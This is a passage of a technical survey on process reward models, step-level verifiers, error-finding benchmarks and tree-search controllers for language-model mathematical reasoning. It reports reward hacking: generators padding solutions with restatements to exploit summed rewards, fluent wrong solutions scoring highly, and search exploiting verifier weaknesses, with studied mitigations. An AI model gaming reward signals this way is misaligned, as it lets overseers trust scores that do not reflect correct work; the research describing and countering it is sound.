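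The two columns differ because best-of-8 selection is graded by final answers. When the team checked solutions with correct answers by hand, a substantial share contained a wrong step, and this was more common on harder problems. A verifier therefore scores better by predicting the final result than by rejecting these solutions. Four published PRMs worked much like ORMs, giving their lowest score to the final step, which usually states the answer, in more than 40 percent of the solutions examined.

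The team's remedy was to keep a solution for training only when the rollouts and a language model judge agreed on where the first error was. This discarded about 60 percent of the data, yet the verifier found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

*SCAN* (2025), which proposes a way to remove noise from rollout labels, describes labeling of this kind as passing a large model's skill at finding errors to a smaller one. The Qwen team's final 7-billion-parameter verifier outscored the 72-billion-parameter judge that had helped filter its data, with 73.5 on ProcessBench against the judge's 61.2. The rollouts probably helped by removing examples that the judge had got wrong.

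The larger of the two verifiers that the team released, a process reward model (PRM) with 72 billion parameters, averaged 69.3 percent at choosing the best of 8 solutions, while the team's outcome reward model (ORM) of the same size averaged 68.9. For finding the first error, the PRM scored 78.3 and the ORM 38.9. Using this PRM instead of the ORM would therefore help a controller a lot in deciding how far to backtrack, but only a little in ranking finished solutions.

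The evidence on soft and hard labels is mixed. Luo and colleagues found that a PRM trained on soft labels classified 70.1 percent of steps correctly, against 63.3 percent with hard labels. Wang, Li and colleagues saw no substantial difference. Zhang and colleagues saw little difference in their raw data, but a clear advantage for hard labels after filtering. They argue that soft labels penalize correct steps, since a correct step on a hard problem may get only 0.3. That low label is a problem only for a verifier meant to detect errors, since 0.3 can be an accurate prediction of success.

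### Combining step scores

To rank whole solutions, the system has to reduce each list of step scores to one number. The common choices are the product of the scores, the lowest score and the last score. They can each pick a different winner:

| Step scores | Product | Minimum | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| ten steps at 0.95 | 0.60 | **0.95** | 0.95 |
| three steps at 0.90 | **0.73** | 0.90 | 0.90 |
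| 0.90, 0.50, 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.50 | **0.99** |

If each score is the probability that a step is right given that the earlier ones were, the product of the scores is the probability that the whole solution is right. The product favors short solutions, as the first two rows show. Using the minimum score instead removes most of this bias, because it rates a solution by its weakest step.

Taking the product or the minimum of the scores is a mistake if the scores are values. For example, the prefixes of a correct solution to a hard problem might have values of 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. The product is 0.12 and the minimum is 0.3. Both are low only because the problem was hard at the start. The last value already takes account of all the earlier steps.

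As this reasoning predicts, Zhang and colleagues found that the last score worked significantly better for PRMs trained on rollouts, while the product or minimum worked better for those trained on labels from people or a judge. The choice between product and minimum hardly mattered with PRM800K's human labels. Lightman and colleagues got 78.2 percent with the product and 77.6 percent with the minimum. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) compared the rules on a wider set of problems, and the last score beat the product on average. Someone using a published PRM should therefore find out how its makers labeled the steps before choosing a rule.

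### Rewarding progress

A value measures the chance of success from a whole prefix, so it can be high even when the latest step contributed nothing. Suppose one step leaves the chance of success at 0.75 and another raises it from 0.05 to 0.25. The value after the first step is three times as high, although that step made no progress. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) proposes rewarding the change in value instead, which gives the first step 0 and the second 0.2. The step in the earlier example, which cut the successful rollouts from 6 in 8 to 1 in 8, gets −0.625.

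When a controller compares several next steps from the same prefix, the two measures rank them in the same order, because all the candidates start from the same value. The difference between the measures matters when the controller compares steps from different prefixes, or when the scores are used to train the generator.

The paper also argues that the rollouts should come from a second model, the *prover*, which should differ from the generator. If the prover always solved the problem or always failed, its success rate would not change after any step. A useful prover succeeds more often after a good step than after a bad one. In the paper's theory and experiments, even provers weaker than the generator could substantially improve it. Search guided by verifiers trained to predict these changes in the prover's success rate was more than 8 percent more accurate than search with ORMs, and 1.5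 to 5 times as compute-efficient.

Progress rewards need only final answers and rollouts, so it is unclear whether step labels contain information that outcomes lack. A single outcome label on a 12-step solution doesn't show which step failed, and the number of possible solutions grows exponentially with their length. Learning from outcomes would therefore seem to take exponentially more data than learning from step labels.

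Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that reinforcement learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards, up to a factor polynomial in the number of steps. This holds under standard assumptions about how well the data cover the relevant steps. They also proved that the change in value caused by a step, called its *advantage*, can serve as an optimal process reward. They conclude that any gap in performance between the two approaches in experiments probably comes from the training algorithms.

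The theorem is compatible with the advantage that step labels had in OpenAI's controlled comparison, because a polynomial factor can still be large. If it grew with the square of the number of steps, for example, a 12-step problem could need 144 times as much outcome data. The ORM that came to agree with human step labels in 2022 is an example of a network learning about steps from outcomes alone.

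### Combining step labels with outcomes

Step labels are precise but scarce, so it makes sense to also train the verifier on outcome labels, which are plentiful and easy to collect. However, the final result doesn't determine whether any particular step was right, especially for reasoning models, which often correct their own errors. PRM800K's labels stop at the first error, so they don't show whether later steps correct it.

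Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, address this by treating each prefix as either valid or containing an unresolved error. For every step, their verifier estimates the probability *a* that the step breaks a valid solution and the probability *b* that it repairs a broken one. If *p* is the probability that the solution was valid before the step, the probability afterward is

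*p*′ = *p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b*

Suppose a solution is valid with probability 0.9, and the next step has a break probability of 0.5 and a repair probability of 0.05. The probability that the solution is valid falls to about 0.46. If the generator then writes a correction with a break probability of 0.02 and a repair probability of 0.8, that probability rises to about 0.88. A verifier designed to treat errors as permanent would keep the score low, and a controller might discard a solution that had already been repaired.

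Step labels train the probability at each labeled step, and outcome labels train the probability at the end. The final probability depends on all the earlier ones, so an outcome label also adjusts the break and repair estimates at earlier steps. Gan and colleagues used a fifth of PRM800K and three outcome-labeled solutions for each step-labeled one. Outcome labels alone did almost as well as both kinds together at choosing among finished MATH-500 solutions (74.2 percent against 74.4), while step labels alone scored 72.0. The combination was much better at finding the first error, scoring 65.8 against 58.3 for step labels alone and 56.2 for outcome labels alone.

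Setting the repair probability to zero lowered these scores by only about a point, but the drop was 3.3 points when the verifier guided a search. There is less direct evidence that the repair estimates are accurate. Human-labeled data contain few repaired errors, so another language model judged whether each step was valid.

### Step scores as training rewards

A PRM's scores can also be used to train the generator through reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely to produce high-scoring text. Wang, Li and colleagues did this with their rollout-trained verifier, rewarding the generator after every step. Mistral-7B improved from 77.9 to 84.1 percent on GSM8K and from 28.6 to 33.0 percent on MATH. With an ORM that rewarded only the end of the solution, it reached 81.8 and 31.3 percent.

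The verifier then became less useful for checking the improved generator. Before this training, picking among Mistral's solutions to MATH-500 problems with the verifier gave 37.3 percent accuracy, compared with 35.1 percent for a majority vote. Afterward, the verifier gave 41.1 percent and the majority vote 42.3 percent. According to the paper, this happened because the original verifier was not good enough to supervise the stronger model.

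Reinforcement learning usually adds up the rewards, and with a PRM this favors padding. Five useful steps that score 0.9 each add up to 4.5. If the generator inserts five restatements that score 0.99 each, the total rises to 9.45. The minimum score is still 0.9, and extra steps can't raise it. PURE, a training method that Cheng, Xiong and colleagues introduced in 2025, therefore values each step by the lowest score from that point on, and they report that this greatly reduces such exploitation. Progress rewards also resist padding, because a restatement that doesn't change the value gets zero reward, and the rewards always sum to the final value minus the initial one, however many steps there are.

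A generator can also earn high scores with fluent solutions that are wrong. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues describe a generator that had to maximize an expression in four positive variables. It assumed that all four were equal, reasoned neatly from there and got 0.75, but the true maximum is about 0.81. The PRM gave this solution a score of 0.736.

To fix this, they subtract the average score of all the wrong solutions to the same problem, here 0.643. The wrong solution then keeps a bonus of only 0.093 for scoring above the other wrong solutions, and wrong solutions gain nothing on average. With this method, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 74.9 percent on MATH-500, compared with 69.7 percent when it trained on final answers alone with twice as many samples per problem. The subtraction may not explain the whole gain, because a version without it scored the same on the 2024 AIME.

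Gan and colleagues restrict the PRM further and use it only when every sampled solution to a problem is wrong, because methods that compare final answers within a group then get no training signal. Even so, the result depended heavily on the verifier. Averaged over six benchmarks, the generator scored 59.2 percent before training and 63.0 after training on final answers alone. Adding their own verifier raised this to 65.4, while adding the Qwen team's PRM gave 63.3. With an ordinary PRM trained only on step labels, the generator scored 59.0, slightly less than before training.

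## How reliably verifiers find a wrong step

A verifier can pass a wrong step, which lets the generator build on the error, or reject a correct step, which makes the controller delete good work. A test has to measure both kinds of error, because a verifier could avoid the first by rejecting every step and the second by accepting every step.

### Three tests of error-finding

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions by twelve open-weight models to problems ranging from grade-school arithmetic to olympiad mathematics. The verifier has to identify the first wrong step in each solution or report that there is none. Three people with doctoral-level training in mathematics labeled each solution, and if they disagreed, up to two more joined until three agreed. The team discarded about 30 percent of the candidate solutions, mainly for lack of agreement, so the test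 probably leaves out many of the hardest cases to judge.

The score combines the accuracy *a* on solutions that contain an error with the accuracy *b* on solutions that don't:

F1 = 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*)

The score is the harmonic mean of a verifier's accuracy on clean solutions and its accuracy on flawed ones, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A verifier that is right on 90 percent of the clean solutions and 30 percent of the flawed ones scores 45, and one that accepts every solution scores 0.

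At launch, OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini scored 87.9 when simply prompted to look for errors. GPT-4o scored 61.9, and the best process reward model (PRM) scored 56.5. The PRMs did especially badly on hard problems. Skywork-PRM-7B fell from 70.8 on GSM8K to 21.0 on the olympiad-level set Omni-MATH, where o1-mini still scored 82.4. Checking steps also matters more on hard problems, because 51.8 percent of the Omni-MATH solutions with the right final answer contained a wrong step, compared with 3.5 percent on GSM8K.

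*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) tests which kinds of error verifiers miss by planting errors in correct solutions. GPT-4o rewrote solutions from PRM800K to add a chosen flaw, such as a contradiction between two steps, a missing condition or a theorem that doesn't apply. Volunteers checked a tenth of the 6,216 cases and judged over 92 percent of the changes valid. The verifier judges every step, and its score combines its F1 for finding wrong steps with its F1 for recognizing right ones. People scored 83.8, o1-mini and a Gemini 2.0 reasoning model 68.8 each, and the best PRM 68.2, compared with 50 for random guessing. PRMs did worst on redundant and circular steps. A redundant step isn't false, so part of the gap between PRMs and people reflects the benchmark's broad definition of an error.

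Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that planted errors may not resemble the ones that models make on their own. For *Hard2Verify*, they had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write stepwise answers to 80 recent problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the Putnam competition and similar contests. Mathematical experts spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps in 200 answers. They counted a step as wrong if it lacked justification or relied on an earlier mistake. The main score, balanced F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of right steps that the verifier accepts and the share of wrong steps that it catches.

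GPT-5 scored 85.8 on this measure and 69.7 on the harder task of finding the first error. The Qwen team's 72-billion-parameter PRM scored 37.3 on finding the first error, compared with 78.3 on the same task in ProcessBench.

Later results are mixed. In November 2026, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) presented *GPRM*, a 14-billion-parameter verifier that scores 74.6 on PRMBench, above every model in the original test. On ProcessBench it scores 75.8, well below o1-mini's score two years earlier. On Hard2Verify, *Reasoning Jury* measured 85.3 for GPT-5.4 in August 2026, no better than GPT-5 at launch. With a more detailed prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 73.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 69.5. The test has only 200 answers, so a difference of a point or two means little.

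| Benchmark | Best model at launch | Best PRM at launch | 2026 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench (first error) | o1-mini, 87.9 | 56.5 | GPRM, 75.8 |
| PRMBench (every step) | o1-mini and Gemini 2.0, 68.8 | 68.2 | GPRM, 74.6 |
| Hard2Verify (every step) | GPT-5, 85.8 | 60.3 | GPT-5.4, 85.3 |

Most verifiers fail by being too lenient. One PRM in Song and colleagues' test accepted 95 percent of right steps but caught only 13 percent of wrong ones. On Hard2Verify, the weaker models marked nearly every step as correct, and even Opus 4.6 missed more than a third of the wrong steps. Verifiers are also too lenient with whole proofs. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b accepted over 95 percent of valid proofs but rejected only 32 percent of invalid ones for the right reason.

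A good score on these tests doesn't predict how well a PRM picks among finished solutions. Song and colleagues compared seven PRMs' scores on PRMBench with their scores on choosing the best of eight solutions, and found a rank correlation of −0.05. However, the PRMs' average scores on choosing solutions ranged only from 72.7 to 75.1, so there was little difference between them to predict.

### Verifiers that write before they judge

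The PRMs described so far read a step and output a number. A *generative verifier* writes an analysis before giving its verdict, so it can redo a calculation or test a claim on an example. GenPRM and ThinkPRM, both from 2025, are generative PRMs. GenPRM can also write and run a short program to check a step.

Such verifiers usually learn from checks written by a stronger model. *PRO-Step* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) describes the full training procedure for questions that require a search engine. The reasoning model QwQ-32B wrote a rationale and a right-or-wrong label for every step of 31,728 solutions. An 8-billion-parameter model then learned to produce a rationale before the label.

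The main benefit of having a verifier write out its analysis seems to be that it needs less labeled data. GenPRM's developers used about 23,000 training examples. ThinkPRM's developers used about 1 percent of PRM800K's step labels and reported better results than scoring PRMs trained on all of them. In Zhang, Jiao and colleagues' comparison, the 7-billion-parameter GenPRM scores 74.3 on ProcessBench, against 56.5 for a scoring PRM of the same size trained on PRM800K. However, the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter scoring PRM reached 73.5 with far more data, so writing out the analysis has not clearly raised the best achievable score.

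General reasoning models can also check steps without being trained as verifiers. Qwen3-8B scored 53.5 on Hard2Verify's step-level task, while the Qwen team's much larger process reward model scored 35.5. In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that specialized verifiers go out of date quickly because general models improve every few months and each new verifier needs fresh training data.

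Written checks take more compute than scores. A scoring PRM reads a whole solution in one pass, but a generative verifier generates its analysis token by token. If it writes 300 tokens about each 60-token step, the system generates five times as much text to check the solution as to write it. Longer analysis does help, though. When Pandit and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120b from low to high, its Hard2Verify score rose from 61.5 to 74.6.

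The verifier's analysis does not always determine its verdict. Zhou and colleagues looked at cases where Qwen3-8B judged a step wrongly. When it accepted a wrong step, it tended to repeat the faulty calculation instead of redoing it, and when it rejected a correct step, it presented a matter of style as an error. They suspected that the model's hidden states already contained the verdict before the analysis began.

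To test this, they had a verifier judge each flawed solution 16 times and kept the solutions on which it sometimes found the error and sometimes accepted everything. They compared the verifier's hidden states between those two outcomes, just before the paragraph that dealt with the wrong step. Adding the average difference to the hidden states during new checks made the verifier stricter, and a vector built the same way from correct solutions made it more lenient. Applying the adjustment to every solution mostly traded missed errors for false rejections. A version that first estimated whether the solution was correct and chose the direction accordingly improved the overall score.

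Another way to use more computation is to run the verifier several times, and the result depends on how the system combines the verdicts. Pandit and colleagues took a majority vote among up to 16 quick judgments by gpt-oss-20b and gained almost nothing. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, instead counted a step as wrong if any of eight runs flagged it. With GPT-5.4 mini, this method found about 90 percent of the wrong steps in Hard2Verify but raised more false alarms.

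Suppose each of eight independent runs has a 40 percent chance of noticing a particular error. A majority vote will usually miss the error, but at least one run will notice it 98 percent of the time. Counting a step as wrong whenever any run flags it also increases false alarms. If each run has a 5 percent chance of flagging a particular correct step, at least one of the eight will flag it 34 percent of the time.

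### What an imperfect verifier does for a long chain

If a generator gets 97 percent of its steps right, it gets all 20 steps of a solution right only 54 percent of the time (0.97^20 ≈ 0.54). Suppose a verifier catches 80 percent of wrong steps and wrongly rejects 10 percent of right ones, and the controller resamples each step until the verifier accepts it.

In general, let *e* be the chance that a new step is wrong, *c* the share of wrong steps that the verifier catches and *f* the share of right steps that it rejects. The error rate among accepted steps is

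*e*(1 − *c*) / [*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*)]

Suppose 3 percent of attempted steps are wrong, and the verifier accepts 20 percent of wrong steps and 90 percent of right ones. Then 0.03 × 0.2 = 0.006 of all attempts are wrong and accepted, and 0.97 × 0.9 = 0.873 are right and accepted. The error rate among accepted steps is therefore 0.006/0.879, or about 0.7 percent, and all 20 steps are right about 87 percent of the time. The generator writes an average of 1/0.879, or about 1.14, samples per accepted step.

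These rates are realistic for a strong model, since they correspond to a balanced F1 of 84.7, between GPT-5.4's two scores on Hard2Verify. The table shows the same calculation for two weaker verifiers. The false-rejection rate for Opus 4.6 follows from its balanced F1 and the share of wrong steps it caught.

| Verifier | Wrong steps caught | Right steps rejected | 20-step chains fully right | Samples per step |
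|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 54% | 1 |
| Lenient PRM (rates from PRMBench) | 13% | 5% | 57% | 1.06 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (rates from Hard2Verify) | 62.5% | 10% | 77% | 1.13 |
| The example above | 80% | 10% | 87% | 1.14 |

In this example, missed errors lower the success rate much more than false rejections do. If the verifier rejected 30 percent of correct steps instead of 10 percent, the success rate would fall only from 87 to 84 percent, although the generator would need an average of 1.46 samples per step. If the verifier caught half the wrong steps instead of 80 percent, the success rate would fall to 71 percent.

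Four out of five rejections in the example are still false, because there are so many correct steps. These false rejections are harmless while the controller only resamples, but they would waste a lot of work if it abandoned its whole approach after every rejection.

The calculation assumes that one accepted error ruins the solution and that attempts are independent, so each new sample has the same 3 percent chance of being wrong and the verifier's earlier decisions don't affect its next one. Real generators often repeat their mistakes. At the other extreme, suppose the generator gets 3 percent of the steps wrong on every attempt. The verifier rejects four in five of these attempts, but the controller keeps sampling until one is accepted. Every such error ends up in the solution, the success rate falls back to 54 percent, and the average number of samples rises to 1.23 per step. If half the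 errors repeat in this way and half are random, the success rate is 69 percent.

If the generator keeps making the same mistake and the verifier rejects it every time, the mistake stays out of the solution, but the loop never ends. Resampling therefore needs a limit, after which the controller backtracks further or changes the generator's instructions.

### Does a second copy of the same model count as separate?

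In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang and colleagues (2023) asked models to review and correct their own answers without outside feedback, and the models often did worse afterward. A model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones may replace right answers as well as wrong ones, which is one argument for a separate verifier.

In *Stepwise Think-Critique*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) later trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to check its own work by writing a short critique and a verdict after each step. The model first learned to imitate critiques by GPT-5, then trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded it when its verdict on the final answer was correct.

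After the first stage, the model's specificity (normally the share of wrong items that a judge rejects) on AIME problems was 99.5 percent for final answers but only 10.5 percent for individual steps. It could recognize that it had failed but could rarely find the wrong step, which a controller needs to know before it backtracks. In one version, reinforcement learning raised specificity for steps to 38.5 percent but lowered it for answers to 82.1 percent. The trained model averaged 48.3 percent on five mathematics benchmarks without writing critiques and 49.6 percent with them, up from 41.2 percent before this training. Most of the improvement therefore did not depend on writing critiques at test time.

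Larger models are better judges of their own work, but they favor it somewhat. In Pandit and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 93 percent of the correct steps in its own solutions and 85 percent of those in GPT-5's. It also caught errors least often in its own solutions. Gemini may tend to miss its own mistakes, or they may be harder to spot, since GPT-5 also had the most trouble with them.

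Pandit and colleagues also found that models judged their own steps correctly more often than they wrote them correctly. The researchers take this as a sign that checking is easier than solving, but the comparison sets a low bar. If 75 percent of the steps are right, a verifier that accepts every step already judges about 75 percent of them correctly.

Zhou and colleagues cite several studies in which verifiers too often accepted flawed solutions generated by themselves or by models of the same family. This lowers *c* in the chain calculation. If a verifier catches 80 percent of other models' errors but only half of its own generator's, the success rate would be 71 percent rather than the 87 percent calculated from its benchmark score. An unrelated model isn't necessarily better, because weak verifiers also overrate the work of stronger generators. It is safest to test a verifier on solutions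 from the generator it will judge.

Identical copies of a model make only some of the same errors. In *Reasoning Jury*, three copies of gpt-oss-120b looked for mistakes independently, then either debated their findings or passed them to another judge. Each copy alone did worse than each of Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the combined verdicts beat all three, at 8 to 16 percent of what Opus cost. This could not have worked if the copies always missed the same mistakes. A second copy can catch slips that vary from one sample to the next, but it is unlikely to catch an error that comes from a false belief they share.

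Outside feedback also helps more when it explains the error. In the same project, juries flagged 877 solutions to problems from the 2026 AIME, and the model that wrote them tried again. The retries succeeded 71.2 percent of the time when the feedback identified only which steps were faulty, and 76.2 percent when it also described what was wrong and how serious it was.

### Solutions that contain their own corrections

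Reasoning models often try an approach, reject it and switch to another. In the Game of 24 example, a model might write "4 + 4 = 8 leaves 8, 10 and 10, which can't make 24, so try 10 × 10 instead" and then finish correctly. A verifier trained on solutions without false starts may treat the abandoned attempt as an error that invalidates every later step.

The usual training labels contain no examples of recovery from an error. The labels in PRM800K and *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) stop at the first error. The ProcessBench benchmark also stops there, because it is debatable whether a valid deduction from a false premise is correct. Another benchmark, Hard2Verify, counts every step that relies on a mistake as wrong, and it uses exam-style answers rather than the exploratory text that comes before them. A verifier can therefore do well on both benchmarks without being able to follow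 a correction.

Zhang, Jiao and colleagues measured how much access to later steps helps a verifier find the first error in a solution. When their verifier was given only the text up to the current step, it located the first error in 49.2 percent of cases, flagged a different step in 37.6 percent and missed the error in the rest. When it was also given the steps that followed, it flagged a different step in only 15.7 percent. They attribute most of the improvement to the verifier no longer flagging detours that the solution later corrects.

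Another remedy is to keep labeling steps after an error. Kim and colleagues do this because a model that has searched for the wrong thing can then issue a better query, so one bad step doesn't invalidate the later ones. Gan and colleagues' break and repair estimates serve the same purpose.

A controller that pauses the generator after each step can't give the verifier the later steps, because the generator hasn't written them yet. When GPRM guides a search, the generator has to extend every candidate step into a complete solution before the verifier can judge it, which uses up much of the compute saved by checking early. Judging each step immediately takes less compute, but the controller may then delete a faulty step that the generator was about to correct.

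## Search rules that choose which partial solution to extend

Once the verifier has scored several prefixes, the controller must choose which one the generator extends next. The simplest controllers use a fixed search rule. Most of these rules are older than language models, and they all require only a numerical score from the verifier.

### Greedy, beam, depth-first and best-first search

Suppose the generator proposes three first steps, and the verifier scores step A at 0.8, B at 0.7 and C at 0.3. The next steps would score 0.5 and 0.4 if the generator continued from A, and 0.75 and 0.6 if it continued from B. The controller gets these later scores only after the generator has written the steps.

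*Greedy search* keeps the highest-scoring step and discards the others. It picks A, continues to the step that scores 0.5, and never explores the better continuations of B.

*Beam search* keeps a fixed number of prefixes, called the beam width, and extends all of them. With a width of two, it keeps A and B, scores their four continuations and keeps the best two, which here both come from B. The controller has now abandoned A without an explicit backtracking rule. It can't return to A later, because beam search deletes every prefix that drops out of the beam.

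*Depth-first search* follows one path while its scores stay above a threshold. When a score falls below the threshold, the controller backtracks to the parent prefix and tries the next-best step.

*Best-first search* keeps a list of every prefix that the generator hasn't extended yet and always extends the one with the highest score. It starts with A, which adds two continuations to the list, scoring 0.5 and 0.4. B now has the highest score, so the search extends B and then B's continuation at 0.75. If everything after that scores below 0.5, the search moves to B's other continuation at 0.6, and then to A's continuation at 0.5. It backtracks whenever the highest score is on another branch, however far back that branch began.

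| Rule | What it extends next | When it leaves a branch | Can it return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | the best new step | never | – |
| Beam | the best few prefixes at the current depth | when other prefixes outscore it | no |
| Depth-first | the best untried step from the current prefix | when its score falls below a threshold | no |
| Best-first | the highest-scoring prefix anywhere in the tree | when another prefix scores higher | yes |
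| Monte Carlo tree search | the prefix with the best record plus a bonus for few visits | when another branch has a higher total | yes |

### Monte Carlo tree search

The first four rules in the table never revise a prefix's score. *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS), which Rémi Coulom introduced for the board game Go in 2006, updates its estimate of a prefix according to how the solutions that pass through it turn out. It repeats four phases until the budget runs out:

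1. **Selection.** Starting from the problem, the search moves down the tree, choosing one branch at each node, until it reaches a prefix that has no continuations yet.
2. **Expansion.** The generator writes several possible next steps from that prefix.
3. **Rollout.** The generator completes a solution from one of the new prefixes.
4. **Backpropagation.** The verifier scores the finished solution. The search adds this score to the record of every prefix along the path and increases their visit counts by one.

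The usual formula for selection is UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees". At each node, the search picks the branch *s* with the highest value of

UCT(*s*) = *Q*(*s*) + *c* √(ln *N*(parent) / *N*(*s*))

Here *Q*(*s*) is the average score of the solutions that passed through *s*, *N* counts visits, and the constant *c* sets how much the search explores. The second term is a bonus for branches with few visits, whose averages are still uncertain.

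Suppose a node has had 20 visits. Branch A received 16 of them and averages 0.6, while branch B received 4 and averages 0.5. With *c* = 0.5, A's total is 0.82 and B's is 0.93, so the search tries B despite its lower average. If B's average stays at 0.5, the search visits it four more times and then returns to A. With *c* = 0.1, B's larger bonus is too small to make up the difference in averages, so the search stays with A.

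Many systems for language models use a variant called PUCT, which multiplies the bonus by the probability that the generator assigns to the step, so the search explores low-probability steps less. Systems also differ in how they update *Q*. Wei and colleagues recommend keeping the best result when a program can check the answer reliably, as with code, and averaging the results in mathematics, where scores are noisier.

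### The method of attack stays the same

These rules choose which prefix to extend, but they don't change the generator's instructions. In the Game of 24, a controller using these rules can switch from extending 4 + 4 to extending 10 × 10, but it can't prompt the generator to work backward from 24. The generator might do that on its own, but if it rarely does, searching longer mostly produces more attempts of the usual kind.

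Wei and colleagues describe this as two nested searches, one over approaches to the problem, which they compare to choosing an algorithm, and one over the solutions each approach allows. Most tree-search systems fix the approach with a general instruction such as "think step by step" and search only over solutions. If the approach is wrong, even an exhaustive search of its solutions is unlikely to succeed.

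A small experiment by Yao and colleagues partly avoids this by making the strategy the first step. GPT-4 wrote five strategies for a problem and voted for the best, then wrote five solutions that followed it and voted again. This solved 90 of 100 GSM8K problems, compared with 86 for an ordinary chain of thought. GPT-4 chose the strategy before any solution had failed, and it could not return to the other four strategies.

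### Tree of Thoughts

Yao and colleagues provided the best-known early evidence that search can help a language model. For the Game of 24, their Tree of Thoughts system used a beam search, which they call breadth-first search. GPT-4 listed possible next steps in a single reply, which avoids duplicates, then judged each resulting prefix three times. The controller kept the best five prefixes after each of the three steps.

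This solved 74 percent of the games, compared with 4 percent for a single chain of thought. Keeping only one prefix solved 45 percent. The fairest comparison is with 100 independent chains per game, which would have solved 49 percent if a perfect verifier had chosen among them. Those chains used more generated tokens per game than the search (6,700 against 5,500) but cost less (47 cents against 74).

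Proposing good steps was harder than judging them in this game. When the team used GPT-4 as the generator and the weaker GPT-3.5 as the judge, the system solved 64 percent of the games. With the roles reversed, it solved 31 percent, and with GPT-3.5 in both roles, it solved 19 percent.

For 5 × 5 crosswords, the system used depth-first search. It filled in the most promising word and backtracked when GPT-4 rated any remaining clue as impossible. It got 60 percent of the words right and completed 4 of 20 puzzles. Without backtracking, it got 20 percent of the words right and completed one puzzle. That version was limited to 20 steps, while the full search could take 100, so some of the difference may come from the extra steps.

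The crosswords also showed that a wrong rejection can make the search miss a solution. GPT-4 sometimes judged a correctly filled puzzle impossible because it didn't recognize a rare word, such as "agend", an old form of "agendum". With these rejections turned off, the search found the solutions to three puzzles that the full system had missed. But it did worse overall, getting 41.5 percent of words right, because it wasted more steps on dead ends.

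### rStar-Math

Tree of Thoughts used an existing model without training it further. *rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used MCTS both to solve problems and to produce training data for a small generator and its verifier. Each step is a line of reasoning with Python code, and the search discards any step whose code fails to run. On training problems, a solution that reaches the known answer adds 1 to the running total of every step on its path, and a wrong solution subtracts 1.

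They considered these records too noisy to use as exact scores. For each prefix, they instead took the two next steps with the best records and the two with the worst, and trained the verifier to score the good steps above the bad ones. This verifier, which they call a process preference model, doesn't have to predict how much better one step is than another.

The team repeated the process for four rounds on about 747,000 problems:

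1. DeepSeek-Coder-V2, a model with 236 billion parameters, searched for solutions, and the best of these trained a 7-billion-parameter generator.
2. The small generator ran 16 rollouts per problem, which gave enough data for the first reliable verifier.
3. This verifier guided the search, which solved more of the difficult problems.
4. The search made up to 128 rollouts on problems that it still hadn't solved.

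The share of training problems with at least one correct solution rose from 60 percent in the first round to 90 percent in the last. For olympiad-level problems, it rose from 21 to 81 percent.

The base model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The scores below use 8 finished solutions per problem on MATH and 16 on the AIME, except for the first two rows, which use only one.

| System | MATH | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
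| Base model | 58.8 | 0.0 |
| Generator after four rounds | 78.4 | 26.7 |
| Same generator, best-of-N with an ORM | 82.6 | 26.7 |
| Same generator, MCTS with the preference model | 89.4 | 50.0 |

The full system beat o1-preview, OpenAI's first public reasoning model, which scored 85.5 and 44.6. However, almost two-thirds of the improvement on MATH came from training the generator, and those gains remained when it wrote a single solution without search.

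The last two rows differ in both the verifier and the search rule, so they don't show how much MCTS contributed. In another test, Guan and colleagues isolated the verifier's effect by keeping the first-round generator and replacing the first-round verifier with the fourth-round one, which raised the MATH score from 75.2 to 87.0. The missing comparison is best-of-N with the preference model, which would show whether the better verifier needed a tree search.

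### Comparing search rules at equal compute

A fair test gives each rule the same amount of computation. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, did this with a version of Google's PaLM 2 on MATH-500. They trained their PRM on rollouts from that model, because a PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels gave high scores to wrong PaLM 2 solutions even in best-of-N. They sorted the problems into five difficulty levels by how often the model solved them in 2,048 attempts.

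Beam search beat best-of-N at small budgets, but its lead disappeared as the budget grew. The result also depended on difficulty. A larger budget made beam search worse on easy problems, which suggests that it was exploiting weaknesses in the verifier. Beam search stayed ahead on problems of medium difficulty, and no method made much progress on the hardest ones.

Snell and colleagues then chose the best search method separately for each difficulty level. At some budgets, this did nearly as well as best-of-N did with four times as much computation. That comparison excludes the computation used to estimate difficulty, which took 2,048 samples per problem, far more than the search would normally use.

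They also found that, with extra computation at test time, the small model could beat one 14 times its size on problems where it already had some success. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) reports a similar result for Qwen2.5, where a 3-billion-parameter model with PRM-guided search was about as accurate as the 32-billion-parameter model on three mathematics datasets.

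A later review, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), draws on findings like these to recommend best-of-N for simple tasks with a large budget and beam search for hard questions with a small one. It recommends MCTS for complex problems, but only with a verifier that is at least 90 percent accurate.

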